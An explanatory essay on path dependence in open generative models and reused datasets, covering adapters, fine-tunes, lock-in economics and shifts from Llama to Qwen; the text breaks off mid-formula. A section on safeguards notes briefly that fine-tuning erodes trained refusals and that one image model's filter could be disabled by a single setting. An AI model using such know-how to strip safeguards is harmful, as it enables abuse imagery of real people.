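# Path dependence in open generative models and reused datasets

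## What gets reused, and what path dependence means

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, video or other material after training on a large collection of examples. Training sets the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Some developers keep these numbers on their own servers and sell access. Others post them online, and people who could never afford to train such a model build on them. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing these files, hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing which model came from which.

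People build on what already exists, so an early release can influence models that appear years later. Economists call it path dependence when an outcome depends on the order of earlier events. They developed the idea for railways and typewriters, and applying it to models and datasets takes some care because people can reuse a model in several different ways.

### What an open release contains

A developer can publish a model's weights, its inference code (the code for running it), its training code, and the training data or a description of that data. A licence sets the legal terms for whatever is published. Anyone with the weights and inference code can run and change the model, even if the developer publishes nothing else. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the code and data are public.

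Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, also distinguish open from closed models by whether the weights are released, because the developer then loses exclusive control over their use. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision. A hosting platform (a site such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes models) can delete its own copy, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

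"Open source" is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Under its definition, users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete training and inference code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer can keep data private if it cannot share it.

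Few famous models meet the OSI's definition of open source AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that Meta's Llama models come with a restrictive licence and without training code. IBM's Granite language models are a less clear case. IBM (2024) released them under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, and spoke of its "commitment to open-source AI". But in *What is Open Source AI*, a talk by the OSI's executive director, Maffulli (2025) listed Granite alongside Llama among the systems that fall short. Maffulli also recorded the objection that people have made thousands of Llama derivatives without ever seeing the training code. The objection seems right for people who want to build on a model, since the weights are enough for that. Someone who wants to know where a model's bias came from needs to look at the data.

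### Ways of building on a model

The model that others start from is the base model. A derivative is a model that someone makes from another model's weights.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, which teaches it new behaviour. The new model starts with the base model's internal design and all its weights, and training then adjusts the weights. The change may be shallower than it looks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more training can bring a hidden capability back.

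An adapter leaves the base untouched and adds a small set of extra parameters beside it. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take one of the base's weight matrices, W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is a small number. The model then runs with

W′ = W + sBA

where s is a scaling constant. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 3.1, a typical matrix of this sort measures 4,096 by 4,096 and holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter with r = 16 needs 131,072 numbers for it, less than 1% as many. Such files are cheap to make and share. But BA is a correction to one particular W. Another model's matrices may have a different shape, and even where the shapes match, the correction fits the wrong numbers. An adapter without its base is useless.

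Quantisation stores the same weights at lower precision, so the copy differs from the original only by rounding error. IBM publishes the 8-billion-parameter Granite at 16 bits per weight, or about 16 gigabytes. At four bits, the file shrinks to roughly 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary gaming computer. Hugging Face encourages developers to upload quantised versions for users with limited computing power. Repackagers, people or groups who convert other people's models into formats that are easier to run, also upload quantised versions. Quantisation can be combined with adapters. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes QLoRA, which trains adapters on a frozen four-bit base.

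Merging combines the weights of two or more existing models. In the simplest version, each weight of the new model is α times the first parent's weight plus (1 − α) times the second's, so the parents need the same internal design. The maker chooses the parents and α, and often does no training. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that roughly 30% of the entries on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, are merges. Across the whole site, merges are much rarer than other kinds of derivative, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to what people usually make.

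Distillation differs from all of these because it copies no weights. A developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, on them. The student can have a different size and design, and the teacher can be a closed model that the developer reaches only through a paid service. The student learns the teacher's behaviour, including its answers, style and mistakes, as far as the collected outputs contain them. A distilled model is a derivative only if its maker also started from someone's weights. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the guide to the description file that accompanies each model, provides for four relations to a base model: fine-tune, adapter, quantised version and merge. A developer who fine-tunes one model on the outputs of another can therefore record the base model but has no standard entry for the teacher.

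### The Granite family

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked each derivative to its parent. One of their smaller family trees starts from Granite 3.1, which IBM announced in December 2024. It contains the base model and 146 derivatives and spans five generations.

Eighteen of the derivatives come straight from the base. Five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantised copies. The other 128 derivatives all descend from two of those fine-tunes, most of them from one. So almost nine in ten members of the family got IBM's weights through one of these two models. If the makers of those two introduced a fault or removed a precaution, the change could reach 128 later models, whereas no one built on the other sixteen, so a change in one of them would have affected only that model.

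The model at the top of the tree was probably also built from an earlier one. It is probably the model described in IBM's *Granite-3.1-8B-Base* card, and IBM made that model by training Granite 3.0 on about 500 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words) so that it could handle longer texts. The card now opens with a notice that a newer version, Granite 3.3, is available, but the older family remains online.

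Trees like this depend on what uploaders declare. The field for naming a base model is optional, and nobody verifies it. More than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent, a figure that *modelDNA* takes from earlier work by Horwitz and colleagues. Some of those models have no parent because they were trained from scratch. Others are derivatives that no one labelled, so the true Granite family is probably larger than 146.

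### Reusing a dataset

Datasets are reused too, though fewer records show where. The simplest kind of reuse is to train a model on a published dataset unchanged. Stability AI did this for its first Stable Diffusion image generators with LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images.

A developer can also make a new dataset by filtering an existing one. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI used a subset of LAION-5B that it had selected for visual appeal and then filtered again to remove adult content. Any mislabelled pictures, skewed proportions or illegal material that the filter misses remain in the new dataset.

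The third kind is harder to see. A developer takes a dataset that people regard as good, trains a small classifier to recognise similar material, runs it over billions of new pages or pictures, and keeps those with high scores. The final collection may contain nothing from the original dataset, but it still reflects the original compilers' judgement of what is good, including their blind spots.

Two models trained on the same dataset can have the same gaps and faults even if they share no weights and neither is derived from the other. Repairing the dataset does not fix models already trained on it.

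### Where safeguards sit

The longest-documented harms from open image and video models are non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of real people and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this material to a small number of open-weight models with weak safeguards, which are measures meant to limit harmful use. A developer can put a safeguard in the training data, the weights, the code around the model or the legal terms, and that choice largely determines what happens to the safeguard after release.

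Developers can put safeguards in the data by removing harmful material before training, or in the weights by training a finished model to refuse certain requests or lose a particular ability. Both affect the weights, so they carry over to every downloaded copy, but neither is permanent. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on harmful examples to wear away its refusals. They can also teach a filtered model the material it missed, but this is harder. In one experiment with text about biological hazards, filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to such retraining as safeguards added after training did, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

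A filter, which is a program separate from the model, can check requests or outputs, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. Stable Diffusion came with one, and Kamachee and colleagues note that a user could switch it off by editing a single setting. Legal terms, such as a licence clause that forbids sexual deepfakes, rely on users being willing to comply. Kapoor and colleagues judge such restrictions hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore.

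In the Granite family, for example, IBM states on the model card that the base model has had no safety alignment (training towards acceptable behaviour), so its derivatives inherit no trained refusals. The Apache licence contains no list of forbidden uses. *IBM Granite 3.1* (Soule and Bergmann, 2024) announced IBM's safety filters, the Granite Guardian models, alongside the language models, but the filters are separate downloads. Any caution in the 146 derivatives comes either from whatever IBM left out of the training data or from something added after the base was finished.

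### Path dependence, network effects, switching costs and lock-in

An outcome is path-dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events, and not only on the merits of the options. *Path Dependence*, a survey by the economic historian Puffert, gives the width of railway track, or gauge, as an example. Over half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, although engineers have mostly preferred a broader one. This gauge spread because George Stephenson, who built the early English railways, had worked with it on coal tramways near Newcastle and saw no reason to change.

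A network effect exists when an option becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. A railway benefits from having the same gauge as its neighbours, because trains can run between them. Similarly, a popular base model becomes more useful as people make adapters, quantised copies and guides for it, which are then available to later users.

A switching cost is what a user loses or must redo when moving to another option. It is high for someone with a large collection of LoRA adapters, since none of them will work on a new base model. A programmer whose software exchanges plain text with a model may only need to change one line and run some tests.

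Lock-in occurs when switching costs and network effects keep users with an option even when a better one exists. In *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, Farrell and Klemperer describe how both can tie individual customers or whole markets to early choices. Switching costs affect people who have already invested in an option, while network effects can also attract newcomers. Economists have formal models of how a small early lead can grow this way.

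The best-known dispute in the field is about the words "even when a better one exists" in that definition. The economist Paul David argued that typists are stuck with the QWERTY keyboard although the Dvorak layout is faster. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the experiments in Dvorak's favour were dubious, that its real advantage was perhaps two to six per cent at most, and that retraining typists would never pay for itself. Likewise, the fact that people still use an old model is not evidence of lock-in. The model may run on cheaper hardware or do something that its successors won't do, in which case its users have nothing better to move to.

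Early releases can also matter when no one is locked in. Users may leave a model within months, but its weights may be reused in a merge, or its training data in a successor, along with any faults they contain. Kamachee and colleagues go further and argue that the first widely available systems set users' expectations and a community's norms. If they are right, a careless early release can do damage for years, and a careful one at the right moment can do an unusual amount of good. If users and developers mostly move on to whatever is newest, safety work should focus on the latest release instead.

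## Why users stay with an early model

Whether people move on from an early model depends partly on how much they gain from using what others already use. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur used a simple economic model to show how such gains affect a market. He introduced it with the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and there is no rule about which side of the road to drive on. Drivers choose more or less at random until one side happens to get well ahead, and then everybody joins it. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and the winning side need not be the better one.

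In the model itself, two technologies, A and B, compete for a long line of people who each need one of them. Half the people like A better, half like B better, and they reach the front of the line in random order. Each person takes whichever technology has the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it for good. The payoff is

payoff = own preference + r × number of earlier adopters

where r is the benefit that each earlier adopter adds. Take someone who prefers B, and write a for the preference part of A's payoff and b for B's, with b larger than a. If n_A people have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, this person will still take A when

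a + r·n_A > b + r·n_B

which rearranges to

n_A − n_B > (b − a) / r

Once A's lead exceeds the preference gap divided by r, everyone chooses A, including people who prefer B. Each choice extends the lead, so B never gets another adopter. The same happens in reverse if B gets far enough ahead.

Puffert reproduces a set of payoffs from Arthur in which each person initially values their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value (r = 0.1), so a lead of 20 adopters offsets the 2-point gap, and the tipping point lies just past it. At a lead of 20, people who prefer the trailing technology are indifferent between the two, and at 21 they choose the leading one.

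Until then the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running score of coin tosses. It takes 21 × 21 = 441 arrivals on average to get 21 away from zero in either direction. This assumes that indifferent people follow their own taste. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that restates the model in terms of probabilities, they choose at random, which lowers the average to about 414. Markets vary widely around either average. Half would tip within about 335 arrivals, while roughly one in thirteen would still be undecided after a thousand.

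A modest head start changes the odds considerably. If A begins with a lead of 10, it wins about 74% of the time. The size of r has an even larger effect on speed. At r = 0.2, the market tips at a lead of 11, after an average of 121 arrivals. Arthur also notes that small subsidies or taxes have no effect once the market has tipped. Someone who wanted the safer of two models to win could therefore succeed with a small push while the two were level, but not after that.

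Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, notes that expectations about what later adopters will choose can worsen lock-in. A programmer who expects one base model to win will write tools for it now, which will help it win.

In Arthur's model, each person chooses once and never switches. The model therefore explains why newcomers join the leader, but not why existing users stay, which depends on switching costs.

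### When a better newcomer still wins

Suppose the market has tipped to A, which has 80 adopters, while B has almost none. A is now worth 18 to the people who like it and 16 to the others. A new technology, C, arrives with no adopters, and everyone values it equally.

If C is worth more than 18, the next person adopts it whatever their type, and each adoption strengthens it further. If C is worth less than 16, nobody adopts it. At 17, the people who never liked A adopt C, the rest stay with A, and a new random race begins with even odds. A's 80 adopters are therefore worth eight points of quality, and a newcomer must be much better than A to overcome that advantage.

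The barrier is lower if additional adopters eventually stop making A more valuable. If the benefit stops growing at 50 adopters, A can never be worth more than 15 to anyone, so a new alternative worth 16 beats it at any time. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market permanently when their returns level off in this way. Returns probably level off for models too. For example, the first adapter for drawing hands properly helps an image model's users, but the fortieth adds very little.

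Markets also stay divided when users have different circumstances. Arthur's example is cotton spinning, where two machines coexisted into the 1920s. The ring frame was more efficient but needed cotton from a narrow range of grades, while the older mule could spin almost any grade. A mill's choice therefore depended on what cotton it could get.

The video recorder is an example of an early lead that didn't last. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* lists VHS, alongside the QWERTY keyboard, as an inferior technology that the market locked in. That is hard to reconcile with the history Liebowitz and Margolis give in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. Sony launched its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977. They could record for four hours against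 Betamax's two, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. The two formats were otherwise nearly identical. VHS won because buyers cared most about recording time, and Sony had too few early customers to outweigh that advantage.

### QWERTY, and what counts as proof of lock-in

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) is more useful here for its account of how QWERTY got ahead than for the usual dispute over whether Dvorak's layout is faster. At the start of the 1880s there were hardly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival typewriters had a more sensible keyboard, the "Ideal", whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Sholes, QWERTY's inventor, had arranged the keys to stop the typebars from jamming, but newer machines didn't have typebars.

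Touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, and its teachers taught it on QWERTY keyboards. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists more reason to learn it. It was much easier for a manufacturer to change a keyboard than for a typist to retrain, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

David attributes the result to three conditions. The parts of the system have to fit each other, each part gets cheaper to use as the system spreads, and people can't easily recover what they have invested. An adapter fits its base model much as a typist's memory fits a keyboard.

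None of this proves that the winner was worse. To show how a worse technology can win, Arthur used a second version of the model in which everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 at first and gains one point per ten adopters. Technology B is worth 4 at first but gains three points per ten. The first person takes A and so does everyone after, although B would have been worth more if more than 30 people had adopted it instead.

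Liebowitz and Margolis ask what these people are assumed to know. If they can all see the figures and expect a large market, they will all choose B. If nobody can see them, no one has overlooked a better option in any useful sense. If one person can see them, that person can get rich by buying the rights to B, selling it below cost to the first customers, and recovering the money later. Arthur had excluded this last possibility by assuming that both technologies are open to all and no one owns them.

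Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists but does no harm, like a lifelong habit of parting one's hair on the left. In the second, the choice turned out badly, but no one could have known that it would when they made it. In the third, a better option was feasible and people knew enough to choose it, but they didn't. Only the third degree is a real failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis think such cases are rare. They also count the cost of moving everybody, so if it exceeds the gain, people are right to stay with the early choice.

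David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, objects that almost no case would meet this definition. If everyone knew they would be better off after paying every cost of moving, they would have moved already. David and Arthur use "lock-in" to mean only that a system has settled into a state, good or bad, that it won't leave without an outside shock. David adds that the cost of leaving may itself result from the early choice. For example, much of what companies spent on fixing old software before the year 2000 was needed because of an earlier decision about how to store dates, although the spending looked like productive investment.

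David seems right that an early choice may have been harmful even if switching away from it is now expensive. Liebowitz and Margolis are right to ask for evidence, though, because people easily repeat the claim that an old product is inferior without checking it, as the Betamax story shows. Their accounting of costs can also hide harm to people who didn't choose the product. An image model can suit all its users and still be a bad choice if it is used to put someone else's face in a sexual deepfake.

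To show that users of a model are in a state of lock-in, then, one has to establish three things:

1. A newer model does what these particular users want better, on hardware they own. A higher benchmark score is not enough if the newer model refuses to make the pictures they are after.
2. They could get the newer model and had reason to know that it was better.
3. They stayed because of what they or others had built around the old one. New users offer a check on this, since they have no collection or habits of their own to lose. If only long-standing users stay, switching costs are the likely cause. If newcomers choose the old model as well, they are attracted either by its network effects or by something it does better.

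If the gain from a better model would not justify switching to it, Liebowitz and Margolis would not consider it a mistake to stay with the early one, even though people use that model because it was released sooner.

### What earlier users leave behind

In Arthur's formula, the number of earlier adopters alone raises the payoff. For a downloadable model, the benefit comes mostly from what those adopters made, and adapters are the clearest example.

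A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two matrices, B and A, to it. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in B and rows in A. Whatever the rank, BA has the same shape as the weight matrix it was made for, so it can't be added to a matrix of a different shape.

Stable Diffusion shows what this means in practice. The software first turns a prompt into a series of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. The network that makes the picture reads these vectors through matrices that have one column for every number in a vector. The width of the vectors changed from version to version, and the matrices changed with it. For a layer whose output has 640 channels, the sizes are:

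| Stable Diffusion version | Numbers in each text vector | Matrix that reads the text | Numbers in a rank-16 adapter for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 768 | 640 × 768 | 22,528 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 640 × 1,024 | 26,624 |
| XL | 2,048 | 640 × 2,048 | 43,008 |

An adapter made for version 1.5 gives a 640 × 768 correction here, which cannot be added to a matrix with 1,024 or 2,048 columns. XL's vectors have 2,048 numbers because it joins the outputs of two text encoders, one producing 768 numbers and the other 1,280.

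Some of the other matrices, which relate one part of the picture to another, are the same size in versions 1.5 and 2. An adapter's corrections to those matrices would load without an error, but they wouldn't have the intended effect. Stability AI trained version 2 from scratch, and two networks that learn separately what a watercolour looks like will store it in different places, so the old corrections would alter numbers that have a different function in version 2.

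A fine-tune usually stays close to its base. An adapter trained on version 1.5 therefore often works, with some loss of quality, on other people's fine-tuned versions of 1.5. This matters for how one counts earlier adopters. Everyone who builds within the 1.5 family adds to a common stock, and someone starting with version 2 or XL gets almost none of it. (Users also had other reasons to reject version 2.)

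Control modules tie users to a base model even more firmly. ControlNet, the best-known one for Stable Diffusion, lets a user fix the pose of a figure or the outlines of a room. Its makers copied half of the base model's image network, trained the copy to take poses or outlines as input, and fed its output back into the original at several points, so the module works with only one family of models. The version for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 360 million parameters, so a hobbyist can't train a new version for another base in an evening.

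Interfaces and file formats can keep users with an early model. Most people run image models through a graphical program such as ComfyUI, where they can save and share a sequence of steps. A saved sequence refers to particular models, adapters and settings, and the settings don't always carry over to another model. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.5 works best at 512 × 512 pixels and Stable Diffusion XL at 1,024 × 1,024. For language models, many people use llama.cpp, a program that runs them on ordinary computers from GGUF files. A model that copies an established design can run in llama.cpp on the day it is released, but someone has to write new code before the program can run a model with a new internal design.

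Developers know that users tend to stay with an early model, and some build new models to be compatible with it. The company 01.AI used the design of Meta's Llama for its Yi models in 2023 but trained the weights itself. A design can therefore stay in use after people stop using the weights that made it popular. Anything Meta had put into Llama's weights, including trained refusals, did not carry over to Yi.

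Some users stay with an old model because of memory limits, which have little to do with other users. The image network of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 860 million parameters and takes up 1.7 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. XL's needs about 5 gigabytes. FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024, has 12 billion parameters and needs 24 gigabytes, not counting its text encoders. Someone with an 8-gigabyte gaming card who stays with version 1.5 may have no better option, much like a mill that could only get mixed cotton. Such a case fails the first part of the test for lock-in. Quantisation eases the memory limit by shrinking FLUX.1's image network to about 6 gigabytes at four bits per parameter.

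The last reason is know-how, such as which words get a good result, how many training pictures an adapter needs, and what to do when faces come out wrong. Much of it circulates informally. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who make and publish their own image models, including a hair designer who works on Afro hair textures and a physiotherapist who makes teaching materials. The paper describes such creators as working without company backing and relying on public tutorials, community documentation and the tools of hosting platforms. Fourteen of the 19 shared their models on Discord, a group-chat service, twelve of them in private groups.

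The researchers recruited partly through Discord, so the true share is probably lower. They also didn't measure how much of anyone's skill would carry over to a different base model. Still, someone who learned from a particular group has an obvious reason to start with the base model that group uses, since most of the group's advice and examples are about that model.

### What makes moving easier

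Several things weaken these reasons to stay, the simplest being that a user can keep two models. Arthur counts technologies as competitors only if adopting one tends to displace the other, and a user can add a second model without giving up the first. Someone can use version 1.5 with an old adapter and a newer model for other work. A market of such users need not settle on a single model, and download counts will still show substantial use of the old model long after most of the serious work has moved elsewhere.

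Shared software libraries make it easier to try a new model. Hugging Face's Transformers library, for language models, and its Diffusers library, for image models, can load hundreds of designs with nearly the same commands. The PEFT library trains adapters for most of them. Someone who has learned to make an adapter for one base model therefore already knows most of how to make one for another.

Commonly used server programs for open-weight language models accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced for its paid service, so switching a text application to another model often takes only a changed line and some tests. Image users who have built up a collection of adapters cannot switch this easily.

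Users can, however, remake the adapters. Someone who has the original pictures can often retrain a small adapter in about an hour on a gaming computer. But most users didn't make the adapters they rely on. The pictures belong to hundreds of strangers, each of whom will retrain only if enough people seem to be moving to a newer model. This is the same coordination problem that typists and offices had.

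Without the original training images, a user can still recreate an adapter for a new base model through distillation. The user generates images with the old base model and its adapter, then trains a new adapter on those images. The new adapter also learns the old one's mistakes.

Users can also apply old adapters to a new model without retraining them. X-Adapter, a research tool from 2023, runs a frozen copy of the old model with its adapters attached and uses trained connecting layers to pass their effect on to the new model. However, the user has to run both models at once, and many people with large adapter collections have little memory to spare.

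A developer can also make a new model that works with the old adapters, but it would have to keep the same matrix shapes and stay close to the old weights. In practice, this means releasing a fine-tune of the old model, which limits how much the new model can improve and keeps the old model's faults.

One can describe all of these methods in Arthur's terms. In the example above, the leader's 80 adopters gave it an advantage of eight points. If three quarters of what they had made also worked on the newcomer, the advantage would fall to two. The old model's advantage depends on how much of the accumulated work a user has to leave behind, and the size of its following hardly matters in itself.

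### Openness as a way to keep customers, or lose them

Developers can influence how much users leave behind when they switch models. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues ask how open a developer should make its model if it knows that customers build up skill with it. They treat openness as a matter of degree, covering documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights.

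The economic model has two periods. In the first, a single developer, the incumbent, sets a fee w and a level of openness η. A company called the deployer pays the fee and adapts the incumbent's model into a product of quality Q₁. In the second period, a rival developer enters, and the deployer can stay with the incumbent or switch to the rival. Better products attract more use, and each unit of use brings in revenue θ.

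Adapting a model to quality Q costs the deployer cQ²/(1 + η) in the first period, where c is a constant, so openness makes the work cheaper. In the second period both developers choose full openness and charge the same low fee, and those terms cancel out. What remains is

cost if it stays: cQ² / (1 + kQ₁)

cost if it switches: cQ² / (1 + η)

The number k measures how strongly use of the incumbent's model builds skill that is of no use with any other model. Use in the first period equals Q₁, so kQ₁ is the skill that the deployer has built up by the second. The η in the second line is the incumbent's own first-period openness. It helps the rival because published tools and configurations make any later model easier to adopt. The deployer stays if its cost is no higher that way, which means

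kQ₁ ≥ η

Openness has opposing effects on whether a deployer stays with an early model. The deployer's best choice of quality in the first period is Q₁ = (1 + η)(θ − w)/2c, so a more open model gets more use, which builds more skill. But openness also makes leaving easier. A lower fee builds skill without making it easier to leave.

Xu and colleagues find that the incumbent has three strategies worth considering. Under "Harvest", it opens up fully, charges the high fee and accepts losing the deployer. Under "Defend", it keeps the high fee but restricts openness just enough to prevent a switch. Under "Dominate", it charges the low fee so that the deployer builds more skill, which lets the incumbent be more open and still keep the deployer.

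Their numerical illustration uses θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, and openness between 0 and 1.5. For k below about 0.19, the incumbent harvests, with openness at the maximum of 1.5. Just above that, it defends, and openness drops to about 0.32, then rises to about 0.42 as k increases to 0.24. The incumbent then cuts its fee, and openness jumps to about 1.14. So as this kind of learning gets stronger, a developer may become much less open and then more open again.

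A rule requiring full openness can therefore also backfire. Under such a rule the incumbent can't keep the deployer at either fee, so it has no reason to charge the low one and raises it. The deployer may then adapt less in the first period than it would with a less open but cheaper model. Xu and colleagues call the result an openness trap when that loss outweighs the later gain from easier switching. The trap can disappear in an extension of their model where the deployer can take some of its experience to the rival.

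The condition kQ₁ ≥ η fits companies that both publish a model and sell access to it, as Alibaba does with Qwen and IBM with Granite. It is a poorer fit for a hobbyist who uses downloaded weights, because the hobbyist pays no fee that a company could raise or lower. Nobody has measured k. Xu and colleagues suggest giving several application teams different amounts of practice with one model, then setting them new tasks with the same quality target and comparing their costs.

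The largest restriction is that Xu and colleagues assume the two developers' models start out about equally capable, to isolate the effects of price, openness and experience. If the rival's model is clearly better, the deployer may leave even when kQ₁ is well above η, as buyers of video recorders left Betamax.

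## Text models: how quickly one foundation replaces another

The text model that most people build on has changed about five times since 2019. Monthly figures for the later changes show how long an early lead lasts.

Researchers shared weights well before 2019. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) goes back to AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose makers distributed its weights in 2012. GPT-2 was the first common foundation among text generators. OpenAI released it in stages during 2019 and withheld the largest version until November because it feared misuse. OpenAI never released the weights of the much larger GPT-3. In June 2021, EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, published a partial substitute called GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that anyone could use commercially. It was a common starting point for fine-tuning for the next year and a half.

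In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan. The smallest LLaMA was roughly the size of GPT-J, but Meta had trained it on about a trillion tokens, compared with about 400 billion for GPT-J. By the end of March, Stanford researchers had shown how to turn it into an instruction-following model called Alpaca for a few hundred dollars, and hobbyists were running LLaMA on laptops. People left GPT-J for LLaMA even though GPT-J had a 20-month head start and a stock of fine-tunes that did not carry over.

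Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Llama 2's lead was short. In September, Mistral AI, a Paris company whose founders included two of LLaMA's authors, released Mistral 7B. The model was small, performed well for its size and was not subject to Meta's licence terms.

### Mistral, Llama and Qwen in the ATOM data

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open-weight language models from November 2023 onwards. It identifies derivatives by the tag an uploader uses to name the base model. A derivative counts only if its base is one of the 1,500, it has more than five downloads, and it is not just a copy in a format for running models locally.

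In December 2023, three months after Mistral 7B came out, 57% of new derivatives started from one of Mistral's models. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and an improved version, Llama 3.1, in July, and Meta's share peaked at 44% in August. Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, rose from 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. By then Meta's share had fallen to 11%, and all European developers together, including Mistral, had 4%.

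The date when Qwen took the lead is less clear. Lambert and Brand put it as early as June 2024, but they also attribute that month's spike mostly to spam and describe Meta as ahead in the second half of the year. The lasting change probably came after Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024. The count can also miss models fine-tuned from copies by Unsloth, a group that republishes popular models in a form that is easier to train. Many people start from these copies, and if they name one as the base, their model is counted only if that copy is on the list too.

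Even so, new derivatives are a better guide to a change of leader than total downloads, because each one reflects a recent choice. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads only in September 2025, about a year after it began to win over people who build on models. By March 2026, Qwen had 942 million downloads to Llama's 476 million.

People who only use a model switch even faster. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many different models, so a customer can change models by naming a different one. Meta's share of the text that open models processed there was 37.4% in January 2025. By August, none of its Llama models was among the month's ten most-used open models, the only ones for which OpenRouter supplied figures. The share of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% the following January. By then, a model that the phone maker Xiaomi had released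 only in December had 27.2%.

Lambert and Brand think a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use, since people who want an open model tend to choose the best one. The dates fit this explanation. On Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, Chinese open models overtook American ones in December 2024. Meta responded in April 2025 with Llama 4, which came out the same month as Qwen 3 and did not halt Meta's decline.

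### Qwen's lead in 2026

Qwen has since pulled further ahead. In a report of 14 August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, according to an extract published by the analyst firm Constellation Research. That was 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models and 4.7 times as many as for Llama alone. Google came second with 82,506. People had added Qwen derivatives at a steady 180 to 210 a day since January, which Hugging Face takes as evidence that developers now choose Qwen by default, not just in response to each launch.

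American companies build on Chinese models too. Citing the same report, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 says in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* that most open models above 100 billion parameters released in the United States in those seven months were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones.

Alibaba's own figures are higher and need to be read with care. The company claimed more than 3 billion downloads in six months and more than 300,000 derivatives, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Hugging Face recorded 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам*. The difference may come partly from ModelScope, Alibaba's own distribution site, which TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* mentions as outside Hugging Face's count. Either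 figure puts Qwen far ahead of Google (418 million) and Meta (227 million).

Qwen has more than 170,000 derivatives, according to Hugging Face's autumn report, as covered by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face报告*, 2026). Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August, and it gathered likes faster than any earlier model on Hugging Face.

### How a few models get most of the use

Whichever model leads, a small share of models receives most of the fine-tunes and downloads. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models, or 1.26%, accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes. Downloads were even more concentrated, with 249 of 714,018 models accounting for 80%. 华尔街见闻 reports that by August 2026, 1.5% of repositories had 99.2% of downloads.

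In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) attributed 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models, but this figure is probably wrong. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which the report draws on, gives the same percentage for 2,875 models, a list made by combining the top 200 from each of 265 weeks.

That difference matters here, because a market can be very unequal in every single week while the names at the top keep changing. To describe how one model rises and fades, Bhandari and colleagues borrow a formula that Wang, Song and Barabási devised in 2013 for citations of scientific papers. The number of fine-tunes c that a base model has after t months is

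c = m · (exp[λ · Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)] − 1)

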